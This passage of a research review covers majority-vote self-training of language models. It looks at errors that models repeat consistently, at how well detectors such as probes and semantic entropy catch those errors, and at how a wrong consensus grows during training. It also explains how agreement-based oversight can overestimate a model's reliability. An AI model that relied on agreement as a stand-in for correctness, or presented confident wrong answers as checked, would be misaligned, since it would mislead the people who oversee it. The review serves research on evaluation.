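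For majority-vote training, the important quantity is how often the pseudo-label is right. Every question gets a pseudo-label, with or without a consensus, and label accuracy rises from 50% for the weaker model to 85% for the stronger one. If the program trained only on questions with a consensus, label accuracy would still rise, from 83% to 89%.

Oversight depends on what kind of errors remain. Suppose a reviewer accepts every consensus answer and checks the rest. With the weaker model, the reviewer checks 40 answers and catches 40 of the 50 errors. With the stronger one, the reviewer checks five and catches five of the 15. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 17% to 11%. But the number of errors the reviewer finds falls by a factor of eight, while the total number of errors falls by a factor of only 3.3, so a reviewer who judged the model by its disagreements would overestimate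 the improvement.

### Self-consistent errors and model size

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how self-consistent and inconsistent errors change with model size. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples are equivalent to it, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They counted two answers as equivalent if each implies the other.

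Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, all instruction-tuned, on questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The counts are plotted but not listed, so the result is more about direction than exact rates. As in the invented table, a steady number of repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

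The number can stay steady while the errors themselves change, because a larger model might correct some of the repeated errors and start repeating others that used to be scattered. Some of the apparent errors may also come from mistakes in the dataset. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, every model that knows the right answers will seem to make the same consistent mistakes on those questions, and making the model larger won't remove them.

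The definition also fits majority-vote training only loosely. Samples are more alike at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.0, the default that He and colleagues used, so some of these errors would not appear in every sample during training. But a wrong answer that 14 of the 15 samples repeat would easily win a vote, even though the definition counts it as inconsistent. The questions also test recall of facts, where a model can store a single wrong fact and repeat it, whereas a long calculation can go wrong in many places and give many different results.

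### How the detectors fared

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

- Token probability treats an answer as suspicious if the model gave its words a low average log-probability.
- Self-assessment asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups.
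- A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise errors in the model's internal activations.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the two kinds of error using equal numbers of each and the same correct answers. The table gives the range across the four models and two datasets.

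| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

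Semantic entropy does worst on self-consistent errors, partly because it detects errors by measuring disagreement between samples, and these errors are defined as the ones whose samples all agree. Some correct answers vary between samples, so they get higher entropy than the self-consistent errors, which pushes the score below 0.5. The fall in the probe's score is more informative because the probe doesn't use agreement. Even in the model's internal states, self-consistent errors look more like correct answers than errors that vary between samples do.

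The last row shows the paper's proposed remedy. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, another probe scores the second model's activations, and the method takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. It is based on the observation that different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

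Larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the score rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3B Llama model and to 0.879 with the 70B one. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the original model's probe. However, the remedy still requires an answer key for some questions, because each probe needs answers already marked right or wrong.

### Reasoning makes errors more alike

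A model can also become stronger by reasoning at length before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated this effect with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with their reasoning mode on or off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the result. The study also allows a less controlled comparison between the two model sizes.

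Althoubi used a collision index to measure how similar the errors are. This is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples for a problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, the index is the sum of n_a(n_a − 1)/[n(n − 1)] over all wrong answers a. For the problem about perfect squares, wrong answers of 9, 9, 9 and 44 would give (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5.

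Each model answered every problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows the average index and, in brackets, the number of problems with at least two wrong samples. GPQA Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten, while the other two tests are open-ended.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 (117) | 0.297 (103) | 0.509 (25) | 0.487 (26) |
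| AIME | 0.141 (79) | 0.096 (77) | 0.263 (28) | 0.193 (28) |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 (135) | 0.609 (120) | 0.771 (100) | 0.744 (83) |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 (100) | 0.590 (75) | 0.748 (65) | 0.771 (48) |

Turning reasoning on raised the index on every test at both model sizes, including a fifth test, AMC. The index also rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi included only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. This restriction matters because the problems a model still gets wrong with reasoning on are fewer and harder, which could have produced the difference. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the conclusion depends on their consistency.

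Model size had no consistent effect on how alike a model's errors were. With reasoning off, the 32B model's errors were less alike than the 8B model's on all five tests. With reasoning on, they were less alike on three tests and more alike on MMLU-Pro and AMC, though the AMC result rests on very few problems. In the study's other two families, Olmo-3 and Gemma-3, the larger model's errors were more alike on all three reported tests. These comparisons don't match the problems across models, so they may partly reflect which questions the larger models still get wrong.

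Multiplying the two numbers in a cell gives the expected number of problems on which two randomly chosen wrong samples match. Turning on reasoning in the 8B model lowers this from 44 to 13 on MATH-500 and from 88 to 77 on GPQA Diamond. Moving from 8B to 32B with reasoning off instead lowers it to 31 and 73. The product falls or stays level in every such comparison in the table. It is not a count of wrong consensus, because it includes problems where two samples share an error and the other six are right. Still, it follows the pattern of the invented table, in which the remaining errors are fewer but more alike.

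Both Qwen3 models' errors were more scattered on AIME than on the easier MATH-500, with reasoning on or off. Hard open-ended mathematics may therefore produce less wrong consensus per error than easier problems do, but it produces many more errors. With reasoning on, the 8B model's expected number of matches is about 7 among 90 AIME problems and 13 among 500 MATH-500 problems, so the rate per problem is about three times as high on AIME.

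Althoubi also measured how often the correct answer won the vote when only a minority of the samples were right, which can happen if the wrong answers are scattered. With reasoning off, the correct answer won 13% of the time for the 8B model and 20% for the 32B model. With reasoning on, it won 7% and 15% of the time. The correct answer won more often with the larger model and less often with reasoning on, but there were too few such problems to be confident in either difference.

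### Errors that build up within one answer

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models of different sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, all with reasoning turned off. The models wrote long factual answers, and a verifier built on Anthropic's Claude marked each claim as supported or unsupported, mostly by searching the web. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the beginning of an answer to the end.

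On LongFact++, a set of factual prompts on many topics, 63% of Qwen3-0.6B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, and this rate rose by 14% by the end. Qwen3-32B started at 11%, but its rate rose by 153%. These relative increases imply final rates of roughly 72% and 28%, so the larger model was still far more accurate at the end. The claim that bigger models are less reliable refers only to how quickly they get worse within an answer. On another test, FActScore, the smallest model started at 97%, so its rate could hardly rise.

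The link between one unsupported claim and the next was also stronger in larger models. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-0.6B's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% after an unsupported one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 29% and 50%. An experiment by Chakrabarti supports a causal link. It used a stronger model to steer the weaker one, from the first error onward, away from words to which the two models gave unusually different probabilities. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models.

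None of this measures agreement between separate answers, so it is only indirect evidence about wrong consensus. The closest result is that average semantic entropy fell from 0.365 in the 0.6B model to 0.255 in the 8B model for the first unsupported claim in an answer, and from 0.264 to 0.167 for unsupported claims that directly followed another. The larger model's false claims therefore varied less between samples. Its true claims probably varied less too. If so, the false ones may be no harder to distinguish from the true ones. The results also depend on the verifier's labels, which Chakrabarti did not check against human judgements.

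### When agreement rises but accuracy does not

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) tested agreement as a measure of confidence, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate course ran the models on overlapping sets of questions, drawing 50 samples per question. The table converts the reported GPQA Diamond rates into results per 100 questions and counts agreement of at least 80% as a consensus.

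| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by consensus | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong by consensus | 25 | 22 | 37 |
| No consensus | 50 | 38 | 23 |
| Share of wrong votes with a consensus | 42% | 46% | 71% |

The vote's accuracy rose from 40% with nano to 52% with mini. Wrong consensus became slightly less common but made up a slightly larger share of the errors, much as in the invented table. This comparison is rough because the nano figures come from a partly different set of questions. Mini and the full model answered the same questions. The full model reached a wrong consensus on about 15 more questions per 100 than mini did, and its vote was no more accurate, at 48%.

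This is the clearest case of wrong consensus becoming more common per question, but the full model isn't clearly more capable. It is larger and more expensive, yet it did no better on these questions and worse on AIME. The result shows that agreement can increase without accuracy improving. Kaihua Ding suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though the study doesn't test this.

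There is no record of the exact model versions used in the course runs. A repeat with known versions on 48 questions gave the same pattern, with average agreement of 0.89 for the full model and 0.82 for mini, and 48% accuracy for both. Some of the agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. When Kaihua Ding shuffled the options, mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on 35% of questions, compared with 56% for the full model. The full model's agreement therefore depended on content more often, but the content of its majority answer still changed on 44% of questions.

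A smaller check with Anthropic's Claude models also showed no steady trend. When at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, their answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5 (the smallest tier), 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7 (the largest). Opus's samples agreed with each other most, but its vote was right on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet, a gap of only about two of the 48 questions.

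The Claude and GPT models often made the same errors. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected from their general preferences among the options. This result isn't directly comparable to the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. The 9.6% includes questions that the second model answered correctly, and the answers were open-ended. Kaihua Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options.

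### Evidence that agreement becomes more informative

In Althoubi's Qwen3 comparison, agreement was a slightly better guide to correctness at 32B than at 8B. It should have been a worse guide if consensus hid more of the stronger model's errors. With reasoning off, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by agreement rose from 0.952 to 0.956 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.893 on the other four tests together. With reasoning on, it rose from 0.918 to 0.939 on MATH-500 and from 0.805 to 0.830 on the other four. The gains are small, but they are the opposite of the GPT-4.1 result, in which agreement was a weaker guide for the full model than for mini.

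Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem at any model size. It makes the estimate of agreement more precise, but *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the most frequent answer is wrong, the estimate converges to high confidence in that wrong answer.

Changing a question's context can help predict whether a model's answer is correct. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. For example, before a question about which record a singer released in 2019, they added that an artist might release a record in any year of their career. Averaged over 16 models, the stability of the answers predicted correctness better than ordinary agreement did on all six tests. On SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall, the average gap between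 confidence and accuracy was 0.39 for ordinary agreement and 0.17 for stability.

This stability was generally more closely linked to correctness in larger Llama and Mistral models. That is evidence against the idea that greater capability makes all wrong answers undetectable from a model's outputs, although some wrong answers stayed stable in every context, especially on high-school statistics questions. Majority-vote training doesn't use this signal, because it samples every solution from the same prompt. The model's confidence may also become less reliable as training proceeds, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that overconfidence grew over successive rounds of three other self-improvement methods.

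## What does training do when the consensus is wrong?

When the majority answer to a training problem is wrong, majority-vote training usually makes the model give that answer more consistently. Its effect on other problems is harder to predict. Some models have improved on new problems after training almost entirely on wrong majority answers, while others have performed much worse than models trained on true answers. Much of this conflict arises because the studies tested different things and used different comparisons.

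### Results on the training problems themselves

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and tested it on the same 30. Before training, the model was right in 0.8% of its attempts, and nearly all its majority answers were wrong. During training, the share of samples that matched the majority answer rose to nearly 1. The majority answers stayed almost entirely wrong, and accuracy fell to zero.

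The model had less than one percentage point of accuracy to lose, so the rise in agreement is more informative than the fall in accuracy. Anyone who measured reliability by agreement would have rated the model much higher after training. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's answers, so we can't tell whether it settled on a separate wrong answer for each problem or on one answer for all of them.

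A larger vote wouldn't have helped, because adding samples only makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. For problems with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues prove that a vote over m samples misses the most common answer with probability at most e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the probability of the right answer. When ρ is 0.4, a vote over three samples is wrong 65% of the time and a vote over 31 samples is wrong 87% of the time. They conclude that you generally can't tell that the most common answer is wrong without outside information, since a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one.

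They also trained larger versions of the same model. The table shows accuracy on the training problems before and after majority-vote training. The last row covers 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Test | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 2.9% → 3.3% | 6.9% → 16.7% | 12.2% → 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8% → collapsed | 2.4% → 3.3% | 6.1% → 17.4% |
| MATH-500 | 50.7% → 62.3% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 74.0% → 79.5% |
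| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5% → 10.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% | 72.4% → 76.1% |

The 7B model improved on every test, while the 1.5B model failed badly on two. But the larger models also started with more correct votes, so these results don't show that a wrong vote harms a larger model less.

Four of the five AIME scores after training are whole numbers of problems out of 30 (3.3% is one, 16.7% is five and 20.0% is six). Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, so the likeliest explanation is that the trained models solved a few problems every time and the rest never. If so, the 7B model's average on AIME 2024 rose, but it failed all 32 attempts on 24 problems. Repeated sampling would no longer recover the answers to any of these problems that it used to solve occasionally.

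The 1.5B model's 10.9% on MMLU-Pro is about what it would score by always choosing the same one of ten options, though the paper doesn't report whether it did. Wang and colleagues' own method, which makes smaller updates when agreement is low, reached 45.3% from the same starting point. This suggests that weakly supported votes caused much of the damage, but their method also uses a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

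*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a reason why weak majorities can be harmful under GRPO. On hard problems, the wrong answers scatter, so an answer can win the vote with little support. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each matching solution a push of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of samples that match. An answer given by two samples out of eight gets a push of 1.73 per solution, compared with 0.38 for an answer given by seven. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of wrong majorities across several tests and found that it rises sharply with difficulty.

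### How much a confident wrong majority costs

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, compared the effects of right and wrong majorities problem by problem. Their method is self-distillation rather than reinforcement learning, but it depends on the same pseudo-labels. It takes the majority answer from 32 samples and gives a frozen copy of the model one solution that reached that answer. The frozen copy then assigns probabilities to every token of the sampled solutions, and the model in training learns to match those probabilities without access to that solution.

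The analysis pools 1,493 observations from three models, where each observation is one model's change in accuracy on one training problem. In the table, a majority answer is strong if at least half of the samples gave it.

| Majority answer before training | Observations | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, weak | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, strong | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, weak | 338 | +2.6 |
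| Wrong, strong | 41 | −3.0 |

Only a strong wrong majority reduced accuracy on average, by 3.0 points. These 41 cases made up 3% of all observations and 11% of the wrong majorities, so they barely affected the overall gain. The loss may understate the harm, because accuracy on these problems was already low. Training was also short, at about a dozen updates for the 83 AMC problems, so the figures don't show what longer training would do in these cases.

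Accuracy rose slightly even where the majority answer was wrong but had weak support, so something other than the pseudo-label must have helped. In a control experiment, accuracy on AMC still rose from 66.0% to 69.9% when the frozen copy was given a consensus solution to a different problem, compared with 76.5% when it was given one to the right problem. Some of the benefit therefore came from the presence of a well-formed solution, whatever problem it solved.

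### Wrong votes and gains elsewhere

He and colleagues tested an extreme case by sampling 64 solutions to each DAPO problem and choosing 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong but had more than 40% of the samples. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them with majority votes over eight samples. In a few early steps, one or two of the 32 votes were right. After step 100, none were, and the samples agreed with each other more and more. Yet the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

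On the training problems, this result matches the one on AIME 2025, even though the two look like opposites. In both experiments, the model came to agree with itself on answers that were almost all wrong. The number of problems can't explain the apparent difference, since one set had 30 and the other had 32. The clearest difference between the experiments is that He and colleagues tested the model on other problems, whereas Wang and colleagues don't report how their collapsed model performed elsewhere. The models and training algorithms also differed, so we can't be sure that the collapsed model would have improved on other problems too.

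He et al. also extended their experiment on 25 single problems, which rewarded confidence rather than agreement. They trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. This training strengthened wrong answers, but it also corrected the model's greedy answers to two problems it hadn't trained on.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the test problems were the two that direct training had already corrected. Direct training had worked on them because the model's highest-reward solutions were usually right, so any training that moved the model towards its most confident solutions might have corrected them too. He and colleagues explain the result in much the same way, saying that sharpening carries over to other problems and helps wherever confidence already matches correctness. Sharpening should do harm wherever the two don't match,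 and testing a random sample of unseen problems would have shown how often that happens.

### Labels taken from a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained on wrong answers on a much larger scale. They started with a published dataset of Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked wrong, and found that over 16% were right, because some problems had several valid answers and the original checker had missed correct answers in a different format. They removed these with the help of GPT-5 models, then checked a random sample of 100 remaining labels by hand and found no correct answers. This left 12,769 problems with wrong labels, which stayed fixed throughout training.

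The model was trained for three epochs with its own mistaken answers as the labels. Its average reward was 149% higher than with true answers, but its accuracy ended up 8.5% to 10.0% lower on three groups of competition problems. The model could earn the reward easily because the labels were answers it already tended to give, so a rising reward was a sign that it was reproducing its own errors.

The model still did slightly better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt. He and colleagues also found gains over an untrained model. But Zhu and Kang also ran a control that rewarded the model just for putting its answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right. Training on wrong labels did no better than this control and sometimes did worse, by up to 5.6%. Learning to format its answers could therefore explain the model's whole improvement over the untrained one. He and colleagues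 didn't run this control, so the same could be true of their 32-problem experiment.

With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels did worse than the untrained model, by up to 6.1%. It had become slightly better at producing an acceptable first answer, but it no longer reached some correct answers that it used to find occasionally. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "correct-answer extinction window" for this kind of failure, in which voting reinforces a wrong consensus. It criticises earlier methods for treating wrong pseudo-labels as a fixed flaw, when their quality can get worse during training.

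Ordinary voting is less extreme than these experiments because some of the votes are right. When Zhu and Kang mixed true and wrong labels, the loss relative to training on true labels only grew steadily, from 1.5% with a tenth of the labels wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong, and they found no harmless share of wrong labels.

### Scattered and shared errors

Errors are scattered if rewarding them pushes the model in unrelated directions on different problems, and shared if it pushes the model in the same direction. Suppose a model includes 45 when it counts the roots in the perfect-squares problem, and drops a minus sign in a geometry problem. Rewarding one mistake does little to encourage the other. But a model that counts 1 as a prime number may reach a wrong consensus on dozens of problems about primes, and training then rewards the same mistaken step each time.

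A model can give the same wrong answer in every attempt at one problem while its mistakes on different problems have nothing in common. Greater agreement on wrong answers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model's errors are shared across problems.

Wilson and colleagues argue that wrong votes misdirect training only to the extent that their errors are shared. Since a single problem's vote has little effect in a large batch, they compare the batch's total update with the one that true answers would have produced. Part of the difference lies along the true-answer update and only makes the step longer or shorter. The rest, which they call misdirection, lies at right angles to that update and changes the direction of training.

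Misdirection depends on how quickly errors add up. The total of B unrelated vectors grows in proportion to √B, because they partly cancel, while the total of vectors with a common direction eventually grows in proportion to B. True-answer updates do share a direction, so in a large enough batch they outgrow scattered errors. If an error is typically as large as a true-answer update, the size R of the misdirection relative to the total true-answer update is given by

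R² = ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here ε is the share of votes that are wrong, ρ_e is the average alignment between errors on different problems, and ρ_g is the average alignment between true-answer updates. An alignment of 0 means the vectors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The table gives R when 30% of the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.022, a value Wilson and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B-Base.

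| Problems per update | Scattered errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The effect of scattered errors shrinks as the batch grows, but shared errors have a minimum effect of 0.30 at any batch size. If 60% of the votes are wrong, the figure for scattered errors across 4,096 problems rises only to 0.08, while the minimum for shared errors doubles to 0.60.

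### Tests of the cancellation argument

Wilson and colleagues tested the argument by corrupting true rewards on solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They flipped rewards at random in one version, and in the other flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every problem, rewarding the shortest wrong solutions and penalising the longest correct ones. They then estimated how closely the average update aligned with the one from true rewards, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means that training moves the model away from that direction.

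| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The comparison between the two versions is strong evidence that the structure of errors can matter more than their number, because both used the same solutions and flipped equal shares of rewards. For majority voting itself, the estimate was between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models measured before training, so the votes' errors behaved like random flips. Estimates slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.

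Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on the hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of them, or 20%, compared with the 7% that would change just from drawing new samples. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems. This is better evidence of transfer than the two problems from He and colleagues, because Wilson and colleagues didn't choose their test problems for being easy to correct.

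The argument depends on conditions that don't always hold. Each run lasted only 26 steps, and each batch contained 256 new problems, so the model never returned to a problem on which it had learned a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse when a model repeatedly trains on the same problems or has widely shared misconceptions. They also found that errors from successive steps were not quite independent. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than independent errors would, but much more slowly than the useful signal.

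The paper's main comparison also leaves out 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch. All 16 samples for each of these problems earned the same reward from the answer key, so there was no true-answer update to compare with. The paper's counts imply that almost none of these problems had a correct sample, so the vote could nearly always pick only a wrong answer. Including them didn't significantly change the estimated average direction, but it raised the misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. These problems could matter a good deal in smaller batches.

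Even in this favourable setting, training on votes improved accuracy less than training on true answers. By step 20, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. As the model trained on votes became more accurate overall, it also gave its wrong majority answers more consistently. The gap between its majority-vote reward and its accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, but stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 when the model trained on true answers.

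### Is it the number of problems or the kind of error?

Cancellation can't explain why He and colleagues' model improved after training on 32 wrong majorities. Cancellation needs a useful signal that outgrows the errors, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that this takes a batch of about 43 problems for the same model. With only 32 problems and almost no correct votes, the gains more likely came from better formatting or from sharpening that happened to help elsewhere. The same reasoning explains another of Zhu and Kang's results, in which training on random integers as answers reduced accuracy to well below the untrained model's. Those labels were as scattered as possible, but the errors had no correct labels to cancel against.

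The number of problems may still matter. In He et al.'s runs with ordinary votes, training was stable on 128 problems and failed on 512, and Zhu and Kang saw clear losses with a set of 12,769. But nobody has varied the number of problems while keeping nearly all the votes wrong, so the difference between the 32-problem result and Zhu and Kang's could equally be due to the fixed labels, the different model or the stricter comparison.

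Wilson and colleagues' theory favours more problems in each update, while the failures at 512 problems concern the size of the whole training set, so the two do not directly conflict. Wilson and colleagues' measurements also stop at step 20, perhaps before a shared error, such as the common push in Ding's account, has had time to grow. Tracking the alignment of errors until a model collapses would show whether scattered errors give way to shared ones.

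### What would follow for stronger models

If a stronger model's remaining wrong votes are unrelated to one another, training on them may preserve or even improve its general skill. Scores on new problems would then rise, while the model repeated its remaining mistakes with more confidence. If the errors have a common cause, such as a misconception learned from its training text, voting could strengthen that misconception and spread it to problems outside the training set. None of these studies shows which kind of error becomes more common as models improve.

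Wrong labels can make even large models less accurate. Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters to translate questions into database queries, using 600 examples written by people. They found errors in 62% of the examples and corrected them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. These errors were human mistakes rather than a model's own consensus, and Zhu and Kang don't report a trend with model size.

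No study here tests, at more than one model size, how training on a wrong consensus affects answers to other problems. Wilson and colleagues measured updates in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but followed training only in the 4B model. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them on the training problems. He and colleagues used a single 1.7B model for their experiments on wrong votes, and Gkountouras and colleagues pooled their models when they separated right majorities from wrong ones. A direct test would train a small and a large model on equal numbers of problems where the two models have equally strong wrong majorities. It would then compare them on unrelated problems and on new problems that invite the same mistake.

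## Can a plausible wrong consensus be detected, and do stronger models help?

A researcher without an answer key can usually tell when a model has stopped writing sensible solutions, but can't use the same signs to tell whether sensible-looking solutions are right. Checking solutions against true answers takes more labels as the model's errors become rarer. A model can also check its own work, and one small model learned to reject about half of its wrong majority answers. There is some evidence that checking improves with capability, but little of it concerns the errors a model repeats in every attempt.

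### Signs that need no answer key

He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards. Three failed with visible symptoms, either shrinking solutions or repetitive text. The other two, majority voting and self-certainty, lasted longest and declined slowly, with neither symptom to warn of the decline.

| Sign | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Falling entropy | Sharpening | Whether the model is settling on right or wrong answers |
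| Shorter solutions | Runs that reward total probability, and some majority-vote runs | Wrong solutions of normal length |
| Repeated text | Runs that reward low entropy | Wrong reasoning that reads well |
| Majority-vote reward near 1 | Unanimity | Whether the unanimous answers are right |
| One final answer across many problems | Same-answer collapse | Wrong answers that differ from problem to problem |

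Entropy is hard to interpret whether it falls or stays high. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster with majority votes than with true answers, but it fell with both. At a sampling temperature of 1.2 under the self-certainty reward, entropy stayed high, but test scores and label accuracy were lower than at 1.0. Length is also ambiguous, since Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that solutions grew much longer during training on true answers.

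Two of the 32-problem runs by He and colleagues show most clearly why a wrong consensus is hard to detect. The majority-vote reward converged in both runs. The true reward stayed high in the run on randomly chosen problems, but in the run on problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, no votes were correct by the end. Someone who saw only the majority-vote reward would have judged both runs successful.

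All the signs in the table come from the model's outputs, so correcting a mistake in the answer key would change label accuracy but none of these signs. They help only to the extent that they correlate with correctness, and training can weaken that correlation.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *CoVerRL* when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with majority votes. Reward accuracy fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, while label accuracy stayed at around 70%. The two measures would be equal if every sample agreed on every problem, so the narrowing gap suggests that the model was giving its wrong majority answers more consistently. This can't have been same-answer collapse, because most of the majority answers were still right.

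They also tried discarding problems on which the majority answer had less than 10% or 20% of the samples. Label accuracy improved at first, then returned to the level of ordinary voting as the samples became more alike. Reward accuracy never improved. Low agreement could identify some wrong majority answers early on, but later the samples agreed on those too.

### What it costs to check against true answers

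Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 88% between two checkpoints. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, using a separate random sample of labelled problems at each checkpoint, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02²

problems per checkpoint, or roughly 3,800. A fall from 90% to 10% would show up with the same reliability in seven.

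Wang and colleagues' six mathematics tests contain 1,304 problems in total, and three of the tests have only 30 each. Averaging 32 attempts per problem makes the score on those 30 problems more precise, but it gives little information about performance on other problems. Testing both checkpoints on the same problems helps more. If 5% of the problems go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, about 1,600 problems are enough to detect the net decline of two percentage points.

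Wrong consensus can develop while accuracy holds steady, so watching for a fall in accuracy can miss it. Checking a random sample of the unanimous answers is more direct. If 10% of them are wrong, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the same chance requires 299 checks.

The number of labeled problems needed to detect growth in the error rate rises even faster. The fall from 90% to 88% increases the number of errors by a fifth. For a model that starts at 99%, the same relative increase would lower accuracy to 98.8%, and detecting it would require about 43,000 problems per checkpoint. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but detecting the same relative increase in them takes many more labels, which may not exist for problems beyond human expertise.

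### Which labels are worth buying

Labels can also be used during training. To test whether wrong votes cause collapse, Wang and colleagues first used the answer key to remove every problem with a wrong pseudo-label. This made training stable for Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without this filtering, pseudo-label accuracy declined before test accuracy dropped sharply. This is good evidence that wrong votes matter, but the removed problems were also harder, and Shafayat and colleagues had already found that easy problems make training more stable.

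To decide which labels to buy, they measure how much a wrong vote distorts the update. Let A_i be the weight that GRPO gives solution i under the true answer and Ã_i its weight under the vote. The corrective advantage gap (CAG) is

CAG = √[Σ(A_i − Ã_i)²].

The next table applies it to invented groups of eight answers to the perfect-squares problem, where the true answer is 8.

| Final answers in the group | CAG |
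|---|---|
| 8 five times, 9 twice, 44 once | 0 |
| 9 four times, 8 three times, 44 once | 5.33 |
| 9 seven times, 8 once | 5.66 |
| 9 seven times, 44 once | 2.83 |
| 9 eight times | 0 |

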